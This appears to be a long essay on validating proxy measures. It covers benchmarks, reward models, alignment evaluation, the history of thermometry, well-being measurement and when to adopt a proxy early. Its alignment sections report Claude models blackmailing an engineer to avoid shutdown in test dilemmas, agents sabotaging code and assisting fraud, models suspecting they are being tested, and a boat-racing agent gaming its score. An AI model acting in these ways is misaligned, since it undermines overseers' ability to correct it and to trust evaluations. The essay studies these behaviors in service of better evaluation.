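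He argues that rankings hold up much better than scores when the test changes. His main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures on which a neural network beat its rivals in 2012, reviving interest in the field. According to a page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, researchers built a second dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. They then trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. Accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, but the designs ranked in the same order on both.

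If this holds generally, researchers can use a benchmark to tell which of two methods is better, but not how good either one is. That would be enough for many research decisions. Similarly, a department could use a flawed exam to choose between two ways of teaching if the better one came out ahead on every reasonable exam.

The results of Desai and colleagues partly support Hardt's argument. Capability benchmarks ranked models similarly even when they were meant to measure different things, such as knowledge and reasoning. These benchmarks may not isolate reasoning, but their rankings seem consistent about which models are generally stronger. Safety benchmarks did not show this consistency, so the argument is little help in identifying the safest model.

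ImageNot was also a cleaner comparison than most people can make today. Every design learned from the same data, whereas companies train their language models on different data, some of which may include the test. A benchmark also can't rank models unless their scores differ. On MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87 percent accuracy, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that researchers now consider it essentially solved.

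### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Developers usually test a reward model by its *accuracy*, which is how often it gives the better answer a higher score in pairs that people or a trusted judge have already ranked. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that the most accurate reward model does not necessarily train the best language model.

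A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a language model is equally likely to write any of three answers, where A is poor, B is fair and C is good. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, so it ranks all three pairs correctly. Another scores them 0.5, 0 and 1, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong by ranking A above B. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the push toward an answer equals its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. For C, the best answer, the push is (0.52 − 0.51)/3, or about 0.003, under the first reward model. Under the second, less accurate one, it is (1 − 0.5)/3, or about 0.167, which is fifty times as large.

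Here, multiplying the first set of scores by fifty would solve the problem. In practice, the problem is harder to solve because a reward model may separate good answers from terrible ones by a wide margin but barely distinguish between the answers the language model actually writes. The relevant quantity is the *reward variance*, the spread of scores over those answers. Razin and colleagues proved that, with other things fixed, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. It also follows that no reward model is best for every language model, since different language models write different answers.

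Researchers tested whether a perfectly accurate reward model can still be slow to improve a language model if its scores are too close together. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used a high-quality reward model to supply the "true" reward. They then made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the language model's own answers correctly. For the first couple of rounds, training on one of the imperfect reward models beat training on the true reward itself.

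Accuracy still matters in longer training. The true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may then fall, so the advantage of an inaccurate model whose scores vary widely can be temporary. A developer who stops early might prefer such a model, but its errors are a greater concern in long training.

### Mixed results from tests of reward models

Two other studies tested how well a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark predicts its results in use. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. They then used some reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects, and some to supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

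In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges of creative writing, which read two stories and name the better one. "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning first, while "answer-only" judges give only a verdict. The researchers trained both kinds to agree with a larger reference judge, which had learned from votes on Reddit stories. The thinking judges agreed with it more often at every size. The researchers then used each judge to guide the training of a language model, and the reference judge rated the model's stories.

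| Study | Use of the reward model or judge | How well accuracy predicted the result |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Picking the best of 16 answers, 113 reward models | Very well, with a correlation of 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 17 reward models | Weeded out poor reward models, but did not separate decent from good ones |
| Razin and colleagues | Early reinforcement learning, 6 reward models | Badly, with a correlation of −0.28; reward variance had one of 0.83 |
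| Raychev and colleagues | Training on fresh pairs of stories, 8 matched comparisons | The less accurate kind of judge gave the better peak result in 7 |

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate using a reward model to select answers from using it to train a language model. When a reward model picks from a fixed set of answers, only the order of its scores matters, and a perfectly accurate one is always the best choice. During training, the language model changes and starts to write answers unlike those in the test, so the reward model has to score answers on which nobody has measured its accuracy.

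In experiments by Malik and colleagues, the results of reinforcement learning dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had been built from different starting models, even if the reward model had a top score on the benchmark. They therefore advise developers to apply the recipe for a good reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

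The correlations from Razin and colleagues should be treated with some caution because one of the six reward models was built to be accurate and slow. They show that accuracy can mislead, but they are little evidence of how often it does so among the reward models that developers ordinarily use.

Raychev and colleagues also compared successive versions of one thinking judge. On the test stories, one version agreed with the reference judge 79.2 percent of the time, and a later version, after further training, agreed 82.3 percent of the time. The earlier version nevertheless trained a better language model.

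However, this result depends heavily on the reference judge, which was an answer-only model from the same family and might favor the same kinds of stories as other answer-only judges. When a different language model compared stories from two of the eight settings, it chose those from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would give. In one of these settings, 94 percent of the stories from the best answer-only version began with the same line. Such repetition is poor creative writing, even if the reference judge scored the stories highly. The study is stronger evidence that accuracy can fail to predict training results under a given reference judge than that answer-only judges produce better stories.

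### From the model to the system people use

To find out whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend, developers usually give the model prompts and score its answers. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that these scores cannot by themselves support claims about how the system will behave in use.

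In one example, two clinics use the same model. When someone asks about a drug interaction, the first clinic's system passes the question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The second clinic's system makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Any test of the model alone must give both clinics the same score, even though the second system is plainly safer. Behavior is a function *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*) of the model *M*, the software and instructions around it *S*, and the setting *C*, so knowing *M* alone is not enough to determine *B*.

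Even when a developer tests a model with good instructions, the result may not carry over to another combination of model and instructions. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three leading models in several setups, including one that gave them all the same instruction to help users check their answers. Outside coders rated 180 conversations without knowing which setup had produced them. The instruction raised one model's ratings to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another's.

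A study of what 16 alignment benchmarks measure found that none gave credit for helping a user verify an answer, for example by citing sources or pointing out what is uncertain. Someone who relies on a model for medical advice needs this help to know when to doubt it. If a benchmark's score is supposed to represent alignment in general, the omission is a failure of content validity.

On this argument, model-level scores have some value but are limited in what they can prove. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in a plain test, a clinic has good reason to worry, even though careful instructions might prevent such advice. A good result is less informative than a bad one, because the clinic may use the model in a way nobody tested.

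### Training on the measure meant for testing

A developer who has a good test of alignment will be tempted to train on it. Suppose that half of the models a company trains would turn out well aligned, and that the test passes 90 percent of the aligned models and 10 percent of the others. If the company uses the test only as a check, 90 percent of the models that pass are aligned. Now suppose the company trains on the test until every model passes. Passing then gives no information about whether a model is aligned, so the chance that it is aligned depends only on how training changed the share of aligned models. Training on the test would be the better choice if it raised that share from 50 to 95 percent, but not if it raised it only to 70 percent.

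Training an AI system on a measure can improve the system, but the company can no longer use that measure to tell whether the system has improved. It needs a second measure that played no part in the training.

Anthropic ran into this problem with a test that puts its Claude models in fictional dilemmas, including some where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave better. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. They also tried training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas of their own. This training was much less similar to the test, but it cut misbehavior on the test to about zero and carried over better to other situations.

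Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, reports that 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. Someone who saw only the test scores would have judged the two kinds of training equally good. The summary also reports that training on good responses cut the rate of blackmail from 22 to 15 percent, and adding the ethical reasoning behind those responses cut it to 3 percent.

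Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original test, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*. But the test covers only the failures its designers thought of. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested leading models as agents in new scenarios and found four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

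Audits kept separate from training are proxies too. Anthropic calls Petri, its tool for having one AI model probe another for bad behavior, a proxy in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a report on AI agents that look for better alignment training. Anthropic also had not tested whether the alignment gains in that report would last through extensive further training on other tasks. An audit kept out of training will still lose some of its value if developers keep choosing the training methods that do best on it, because that selection optimizes for the audit's results.

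### When the model suspects a test

A language model that recognizes a test could behave unusually well during it, so even a measure that nobody has trained on could be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

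A model may wonder whether a situation is a test and then do what it would have done anyway, so this figure does not show that suspicion made the model behave better. But such a high rate leaves evaluators few cases for comparison. In a set of 500 cases, a rate of 96 percent would leave only 20 in which the model did not mention that it might be in a test. If it misbehaved in 5 percent of unsuspecting cases, evaluators would expect to see only one instance of misbehavior among those 20. They also could not be sure that those cases were free of suspicion, since a model might notice a test without mentioning it.

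We also can't assume that the rate would be similar elsewhere. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) insist that claims about evaluation awareness need to state the conditions, the number of cases and how they were scored. A model might treat a dramatic fictional dilemma as a possible test, but not an ordinary coding task. The most direct remedy is to study ordinary use, which involves no test.

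### What a proper validation would require

A company that wants to reward its customer-service chatbot with an honesty score from a language-model judge should first write down what it expects to happen. It might predict that training on the score will halve the share of conversations in which the chatbot promises a refund the customer is not owed, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, without increasing the number of valid refunds it refuses. The company should also write down what result would make it drop the score. Otherwise, it could easily find some number that improved and call the trial a success.

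The company then needs a measure that it doesn't use to train the chatbot or to choose between versions. A second language-model judge with the same instructions would be a poor choice, because judges that share a method tend to agree whether or not they are right. Staff could instead compare a random sample of the chatbot's promises with the company's refund rules. If the company uses this comparison to choose which of several versions to release, it will need a fresh sample to evaluate the chosen version.

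Finally, the company has to check what happens when customers use the chatbot. It can randomly assign customers to the old chatbot or the new one, with the same instructions and software it plans to use later, and track what happens to their refunds. It would need about 4,700 conversations with each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A trial of that size is cheap for a large company and far more informative than another benchmark, but it would not rule out rare disasters. If none of the 4,700 conversations with the new chatbot led to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,600.

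## What can count as a test when the target is a value

A company can compare its chatbot's promises with its refund rules, and a heart trial can count deaths. Suppose instead that a city council wants its residents to live well and plans to fund neighborhood programs according to how much each raises residents' scores on a life-satisfaction questionnaire. After five years, the council can easily check whether the scores rose. But to check whether residents' lives got better, it seems to need another measure of how well they live, and that measure would need validating too. The same regress could arise for any proxy for fairness or good conduct.

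### How physicists came to trust thermometers

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, found this regress in the measurement of temperature. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* (2023), he recalls asking himself how anyone knows that a thermometer is right. A mercury thermometer is accurate if mercury expands evenly as the temperature rises. Checking this by plotting the volume of mercury against the real temperature requires a thermometer one already trusts. A good theory of heat could predict the expansion, but physicists needed trustworthy thermometers to develop one.

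They could not ignore the problem, because different types of thermometer gave different readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's 2004 book, compares thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published a test of which thermometer fluid was most accurate. He mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water and assumed that the mixture's temperature must be exactly halfway between the two, which was 40 degrees on his scale. The mercury thermometer came closest, at 38.6. But he was also assuming that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which was no better established than the accuracy of the thermometer. John Dalton argued that such mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated, and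 another theory of heat implied that they must be cooler.

Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, used a less ambitious test. An object can have only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees, so Regnault relied on air for temperatures above 100 degrees. His test needed almost no theory of heat, but it could not have settled which type to use if several had each been consistent while disagreeing with one another.

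Chang calls the wider process *epistemic iteration*. Investigators start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to learn something, and then use what they learned to correct the standard. The first standard of temperature was touch. People trusted early liquid-filled tubes because the liquid rose when things felt warmer, but they later trusted the tubes over their own hands. An old experiment shows why. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but the tube gives a single reading.

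### Whether judgments of value can improve in the same way

People's judgments about their own lives can also conflict. *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (Lange and Grünbaum, 2023) describes experiments in which people reported more satisfaction with their lives if they had just found a dime. If finding a dime changes how someone rates the same life, much as lukewarm water feels cool to a warmed hand and warm to a chilled one, a measure that averages over many days could improve on a single answer. Some attempts to repeat such experiments found small effects or none, so these judgments may be steadier than the early results suggested.

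Regnault's test also relied on temperature having one value in any situation, and well-being may not be like that. Alexandrova, a philosopher who studies how to measure well-being, argues for "construct pluralism" instead of a single account, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*. When psychiatrists worried that their diagnostic categories kept changing, Chang similarly told them that there may be several good ways to classify illness, and that changing the categories is acceptable if each revision builds on what was learned from the last. If well-being has several forms, two questionnaires may give different results because they measure different forms, and the council cannot conclude from this that either is faulty.

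Another difference is that people react to being measured. The water's temperature did not change when physicists trusted thermometers over their hands. But giving a score priority over someone's own sense of how their life is going may change what they want, as step counts did for the friends of Nguyen's relative. The person may then agree with the score because it has changed what they want. Physicists also had a good reason to distrust their hands, because one hand contradicted the other. A council could likewise correct residents' judgments only where they conflict by the residents' own standards. It could then discount the effect of a dime, but not the views of residents who consistently say that a high-scoring program has made their neighborhood worse.

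Correction also takes time. Regnault's results came seventy-five years after De Luc's book. Chang admits that iteration can reach a dead end, and investigators then have to start again from somewhere else. Starting again is much easier if no contracts or careers depend on the old standard.

### Validity as fit with everything else people know

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses the regress in psychology. It describes a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. A rigidity test could give a different result and be just as good as the psychiatrist's rating, so the rating cannot be an unquestioned standard.

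Their solution was to check a test against a whole theory instead of a single standard. A concept such as anxiety gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a system of laws that connect it to other concepts and to things people can observe. The test is valid to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. In later studies, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how much painful shocks impair thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A theory of anxiety predicts this pattern, whereas scores that measured ambition should have correlated somewhat with career aims.

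Researchers can put rough limits on a test's validity without a perfect standard. Suppose creativity is defined to exclude knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a puzzle that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is 0.60², or 36 percent. That share therefore probably lies between 36 and 84 percent, and more studies could narrow the range.

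The network can also help people judge whether a measure works even when people are trying to raise it. Cronbach and Meehl count it in a test's favor if coaching raises both pupils' scores and how well they think in school, but if coaching raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure of thinking. The council could reward a few neighborhoods for higher satisfaction scores, then see whether friendships, sleep and health improve as its theory of a good life predicts.

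Cronbach and Meehl wrote that until there is evidence that a test is valid, a user has "no justification for employing the test as a basis for terminal decisions" and should treat it only as a source of suggestions to confirm by other means. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack says that few psychologists do the work this standard requires and concludes that the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

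A network is also easy to adjust after a prediction fails, because the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require fresh data after any revision. They also point out that people who define a concept differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If one person thinks fairness means equal treatment and another thinks it means equal results, the same finding may convince one that a fairness score is valid and the other that it is not.

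### Two measures of well-being that both pass

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, defend this method in principle and compare it to Chang's account of temperature. They object that researchers who measure well-being apply it too loosely. Part of the evidence for the popular Satisfaction with Life Scale came from 53 elderly people in Illinois, whose scores correlated at 0.43 with interviewers' ratings of how active and self-directed they were. Nearly everything in this field seems to correlate with nearly everything else, so two quite different measures can both look plausible.

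People's evaluations of their lives track material prosperity more closely than their reports of recent feelings do. Those reports more closely track whether people had friends to count on, learned something new and chose how to spend their time. Some researchers prefer life evaluations because they respond more to income and good government. But that assumes income and good government matter most to well-being, which is part of what the measures were supposed to show. If well-being consists of pleasant feelings, income may matter less than policymakers think. A council that relied on life evaluations might fund job training, while one that relied on feelings might fund clubs and parks, and statistics alone could not show which was right.

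Statistics can also lead researchers to ask about the wrong things. The designers of PANAS, a common mood questionnaire, started with a long list of English mood words and removed those that added little statistically. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but omits joy, sadness and tranquillity. Alexandrova and Haybron therefore want researchers to assess *normative validity* as well, meaning how far a measure captures what is important about the thing it measures. At the very least, it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being treats what it measures as important. This test won't exclude much, because philosophers disagree enough that most measures have some theory that supports them. But it would require the council to explain why alertness matters before spending money to increase it.

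Lange and Grünbaum point out that fit with evidence can answer a skeptic about well-being measures only if evidence can change our theories of what well-being is. Some philosophers think it cannot. They could accept every correlation in the network as a fact about things that tend to accompany well-being, and still deny that the questionnaire measures well-being itself. On their view, someone certain that friendship is part of a good life can still use evidence to find out whether satisfaction scores rise with friendship, but cannot learn from the scores that friendship matters.

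### Finding the right formula first

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asks much more of a proxy than a good fit with present evidence. He retells the story of a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and heavy lumps when they rewarded it for weight. Wentworth rejects the common conclusion that every proxy fails under enough pressure, and he gives a counterexample from information security.

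Suppose engineers worry that a device leaks secrets by radio, so they make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the secret one. A clever adversary may still be able to read the secret. For example, let the secret *S* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal *L* be *S*². Their correlation is zero, because the average of *S* × *S*² is zero and so is the average of *S*. Yet whenever the leak is 0, the adversary knows that the secret is 0. The engineers should have used *mutual information*:

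I(*S*; *L*) = Σ p(*s*, *l*) log₂ [p(*s*, *l*) / (p(*s*) p(*l*))].

The mutual information between the secret and the leak is about 0.92 bits here, out of the 1.58 bits in the secret. If it were zero, the two would be independent, and nobody could learn anything about the secret from the leak, however hard they tried. Wentworth calls a formulation this robust a *True Name*. He wants researchers to find True Names for the ideas that matter in AI alignment, because powerful AI systems will put extreme pressure on any proxy.

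To test a True Name, one shows, by both proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies the formula also has the other properties people expect. In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth gives the example of force. We trust our definition of force largely because its equality with mass times acceleration has held in repeated experiments. The laws relating force to other quantities also form a nomological network, but they are far more dependable than those in psychology.

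One commenter objected that no finite set of measurements can show that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that a small error does little harm if it is small everywhere. Suppose a proxy *P* never differs from true utility *U* by more than *ε*. Let *a* be the option with the highest *P* and *b* the option with the highest *U*. Then

*U*(*a*) ≥ *P*(*a*) − *ε* ≥ *P*(*b*) − *ε* ≥ *U*(*b*) − 2*ε*,

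so maximizing the proxy loses at most 2*ε*. The reply works only if someone can establish the limit *ε* for every option, including those nobody has tried. Another commenter noted that engineers can do something like this by putting a thick lead wall around the device, because they know how radio waves and lead behave. Nobody understands human values that well.

Human values may not have a True Name, and Wentworth himself adds "insofar as such a thing exists". Security engineers agreed that an adversary should learn nothing, and a theorem could connect the formula to that aim. A similar theorem about well-being would have to start from a statement of what makes a life good, and people disagree about that. Wentworth suggests possible substitutes, such as a formulation of "do what I mean" or of corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system lets people correct it. Narrower aims like these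 seem more promising, because keeping medical records secret should be easier to define mathematically than being kind.

If the council followed Wentworth's standard, it could hardly adopt any measure of well-being. The standard would be too strict for a survey that nobody tries very hard to manipulate, but it is more reasonable for an AI system that could do irreversible harm. Wentworth also concedes that nail makers eventually learned to produce good nails without a formula, mainly because of competition and reputation. Buyers could refuse bad nails even if they couldn't have defined a good one.

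### If there are no true values to compare with

Some alignment researchers doubt that people have a definite set of true values for a proxy to match. Anyone who infers values from behavior has to decide which behavior counts, which choices were mistakes, what to do when a person wants different things on different days, and how to extend the answer to new situations. Suppose a resident smokes every day and says she wants to quit. One observer might treat the smoking as a lapse and conclude that she values her health, while another might take her words as politeness and conclude that she values smoking. Both interpretations may fit everything she has done so far, but they support opposite policies.

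This may show only that true values are hard to find, not that they don't exist. Either way, the council has none to compare its scores with, so the distinction makes little practical difference to it. Proxies are also no safer if true values don't exist. If optimizing a proxy can go wrong even when there is a definite target, it can surely go wrong when there isn't one.

People can also recognize some failures without a complete account of what they want. OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. The system learned to circle endlessly and collect bonuses, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. That is a failure on any sensible interpretation of what the designers wanted. Neth's conditions for harm likewise require only a few comparisons between outcomes, not a full theory of value.

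So the council can still adopt a score prematurely on this view. It can list several interpretations of a good life that residents consider reasonable, and judge the results of a trial by each of them. Repairing damp housing may look good on every interpretation, and coaching people to give cheerful answers should look bad on all of them. A scheme that raises incomes but lengthens commutes may raise life evaluations and make daily feelings worse. Adoption is premature if the council gives the score authority before it knows which of these kinds of program will raise it. If interpretations conflict, more data may not settle the matter, and the council has to choose between values and defend its choice openly.

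Residents may also care how the council infers their values. Someone might accept a conclusion drawn from interviews but object to the same conclusion drawn from phone records. This approach's weak point is its list of reasonable interpretations. If the list is too long, almost any result will fit one of them, and if it is too short, the council is in effect using a single standard again without admitting it.

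### Clear cases, agreement and later endorsement

Clear cases can show that a measure is invalid, whatever theory of value one holds. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova gives the example of unaccompanied refugee children in a freezing Europe, whose well-being is very low because they lack safety, sustenance and care. The council could test a questionnaire against such cases before adopting it, and should reject one that rated these children as doing well. But passing proves little, because most choices between programs are much less clear-cut. The most useful clear cases are outcomes that people might produce when they try to raise the score. The council could pay a few volunteers to coach their neighbors in giving cheerful answers, and check whether the scores rise even though the neighbors' lives haven't improved.

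Agreement among independent methods can help with closer cases. Lange and Grünbaum compare it to eyewitnesses who separately report the same event. Wedgwood, for example, measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. The NYU slides quote Chang's judgment that these rival standards were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". That was still a good reason to prefer them, since unrelated methods are unlikely to share an error. Methods for judging a good life are harder to keep independent. A questionnaire, an interview and a friend's report may all reflect the same culture's ideas about success. If these methods disagree, the council may have found two different values instead of one faulty method.

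The council can also ask residents, after they have lived with a program, whether they are glad to have it. This gives the people affected a say in what counts as an improvement, without requiring a formula or a complete theory of well-being. But it takes time, and the program may have changed the standards by which residents judge it. To check for this, the council could introduce the program in a randomly chosen half of its neighborhoods. Two years later, it could describe the results to residents of both halves and ask whether they would want them. If both groups approve, the approval is probably not just a result of changed standards. If only the residents who had the program approve, they may have discovered something good that outsiders cannot appreciate, or they may have grown used to something worse. The council would then have to ask them for their reasons, and also talk to people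 who dropped out or moved away.

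## When to wait for outcomes and when to adopt early

While the council tests its life-satisfaction score, it still has to fund neighborhood programs. It could use the score now and drop it if the trial goes badly, or keep its present method until the results are in. Waiting has risks too, because if the score is valid, residents go without its benefits in the meantime. The better choice depends largely on how quickly the council could stop using the score if it proved invalid.

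### What waiting is worth

Economists developed the basic case for delay in work on land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, considered irreversible developments, such as building on wild land. Someone who waits can still build next year, but someone who builds now cannot change course after learning that the land was worth more wild. Keeping that choice open therefore has value, even if building looks better on today's evidence.

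Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the idea with two periods. Let B(1, θ) be the second-period benefit if the land is developed and B(0, θ) the benefit if it is not, where θ stands for whatever people learn between the periods. The *option value* of waiting is

E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}.

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning θ, and the second is the result of choosing beforehand, based on averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns θ can always ignore it. It does not depend on a dislike of risk. But it is zero if no information arrives or if the information could not change the choice. The OECD therefore applies the idea where uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn occur together.

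Suppose the council thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its score is valid. Funding programs by a valid score would bring residents 10 units of benefit a year, and funding them by an invalid one would cost them 20. The council plans ten years ahead, and a trial would settle the question in one year. Suppose also that once the council adopts the score, it cannot drop it. The expected results are:

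- Adopting now: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10
- Waiting a year, learning nothing, then adopting: 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 180 = 9
- Waiting a year for the trial, then adopting the score only if it is valid: 0.7 × 90 = 63

The option value is 63 − 9, or 54 units. An analyst who used only averages would compare 10 with 9 and adopt the score immediately. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, have replaced uncertain future benefits with averages.

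### How removal time changes the answer

Few proxies are literally permanent. Let *p* be the probability that a proxy is valid, *g* its yearly gain if it is, and *h* its yearly cost if it isn't. The test takes *τ* years, the plan covers *T* years, and the institution finishes removing an invalid proxy *L* years after adopting it. The expected results are then

- adopting now: *p*·*g*·*T* − (1 − *p*)·*h*·*L*
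- waiting for the test: *p*·*g*·(*T* − *τ*)

Adopting now is better when

*p*·*g*·*τ* > (1 − *p*)·*h*·*L*.

The left side is the expected benefit lost by waiting, and the right side is the expected harm before the proxy is removed. *T* cancels, so the length of the plan doesn't affect which choice is better, as long as the proxy would be fully removed before the plan ends.

The table uses the council's numbers. Its last column gives the value of *p* at which the two choices would be equally good.

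| Years until removal (*L*) | Adopt now | Wait | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 63 | 67% |
| 2 | 58 | 63 | 80% |
| 5 | 40 | 63 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 63 | 95% |

Early adoption is slightly better than waiting if the council can drop the score as soon as the trial fails, and much worse if removal takes until year five. The two choices are equal when *L* is 14 months. The trial takes 12 of those months, so the council would have only two to cancel its contracts, retrain its staff and find another way to fund programs. By comparison, the hospital program took about four years to relax its antibiotic deadline by two hours.

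Longer tests favor early adoption less than one might expect, because they also prolong the harm from an invalid proxy. Write *L* as *τ* + *R*, where *R* is the time that removal takes after the result. Adopting now is better when

*τ*·[*p*·*g* − (1 − *p*)·*h*] > (1 − *p*)·*h*·*R*.

For the council, this means *τ* > 6*R*. If removal takes one year, the trial would have to last more than six years for early adoption to be the better choice. If the expression in square brackets is zero or negative, early adoption is not the better choice, however long the test takes.

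The calculation assumes a perfect test that works equally well whether or not the institution has already adopted the proxy. Real tests let some invalid proxies through, which makes waiting less valuable. But early adoption can also spoil a test. If every neighborhood starts using the score at once, the council has no neighborhoods left for comparison and may not discover a flaw in the score for years.

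*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, a new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. Suppose they start out believing there is a 30 percent chance that a disaster will come, and that if one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without one, the probability falls to about 14 percent. A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the current risk of disaster, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the resulting loss. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting where the possible damage is smallest.

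Firms in this model adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage, and officials choosing a proxy score can do the same. If the officials bear only 5 of the 20 units of yearly harm, their own break-even removal time rises from 14 months to 56, so they would adopt the score in many cases where residents would do better to wait.

### The case for adopting early

The council loses 7 units by waiting in this example, and for some people a delay removes the whole benefit. A patient with a year to live gains nothing from a trial that will end in two years. A drug with the council's odds and payoffs would give that patient an expected 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit a year, so taking it now is better than waiting. The option value of waiting goes to later patients, who will be alive to use the trial's result. A regulator has to decide for both groups, so it has to include the first group's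 loss from the delay.

But large benefits alone do not justify hurry, because doubling both *g* and *h* leaves the choice unchanged. Acemoglu and Lensman find that if a technology's potential damage grows with its power, and a disaster would be bad enough, people should eventually adopt it more slowly if it improves faster. Rapid growth makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses relatively little, while an irreversible disaster destroys much more.

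People who wait for a valid proxy still use untested ones in the meantime, which is another argument for early adoption. A council with no satisfaction score may fund whichever neighborhoods complain loudest, and a department with no publication count may hire people its senior members already know. The gains and losses in the model should therefore be relative to present practice. If the council's present method is 4 units a year worse than the council assumed, *g* rises to 14 and *h* falls to 16, and the break-even removal time rises from 14 months to about two years.

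That can change a close decision, but not one where removal would take five years. Critics of informal methods also tend to overlook that fewer people know how to exploit them. If there is no score, residents can't coach one another on how to raise it. The sensible response is to include the council's present practice in the trial and judge the score against that, not against perfection.

The hardest argument to answer is that a test without pressure may show nothing about how people behave under pressure. The economist Joshua Gans makes this point about Acemoglu and Lensman's model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In the model, people learn about harms as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite case, in which harms appear only in real use.

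His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* in each, and if it is harmful, which has probability *μ*, it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The chance of discovering the harm equals the scale of adoption. If people can reverse adoption, adopting fully in the first period has an expected value of

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*,

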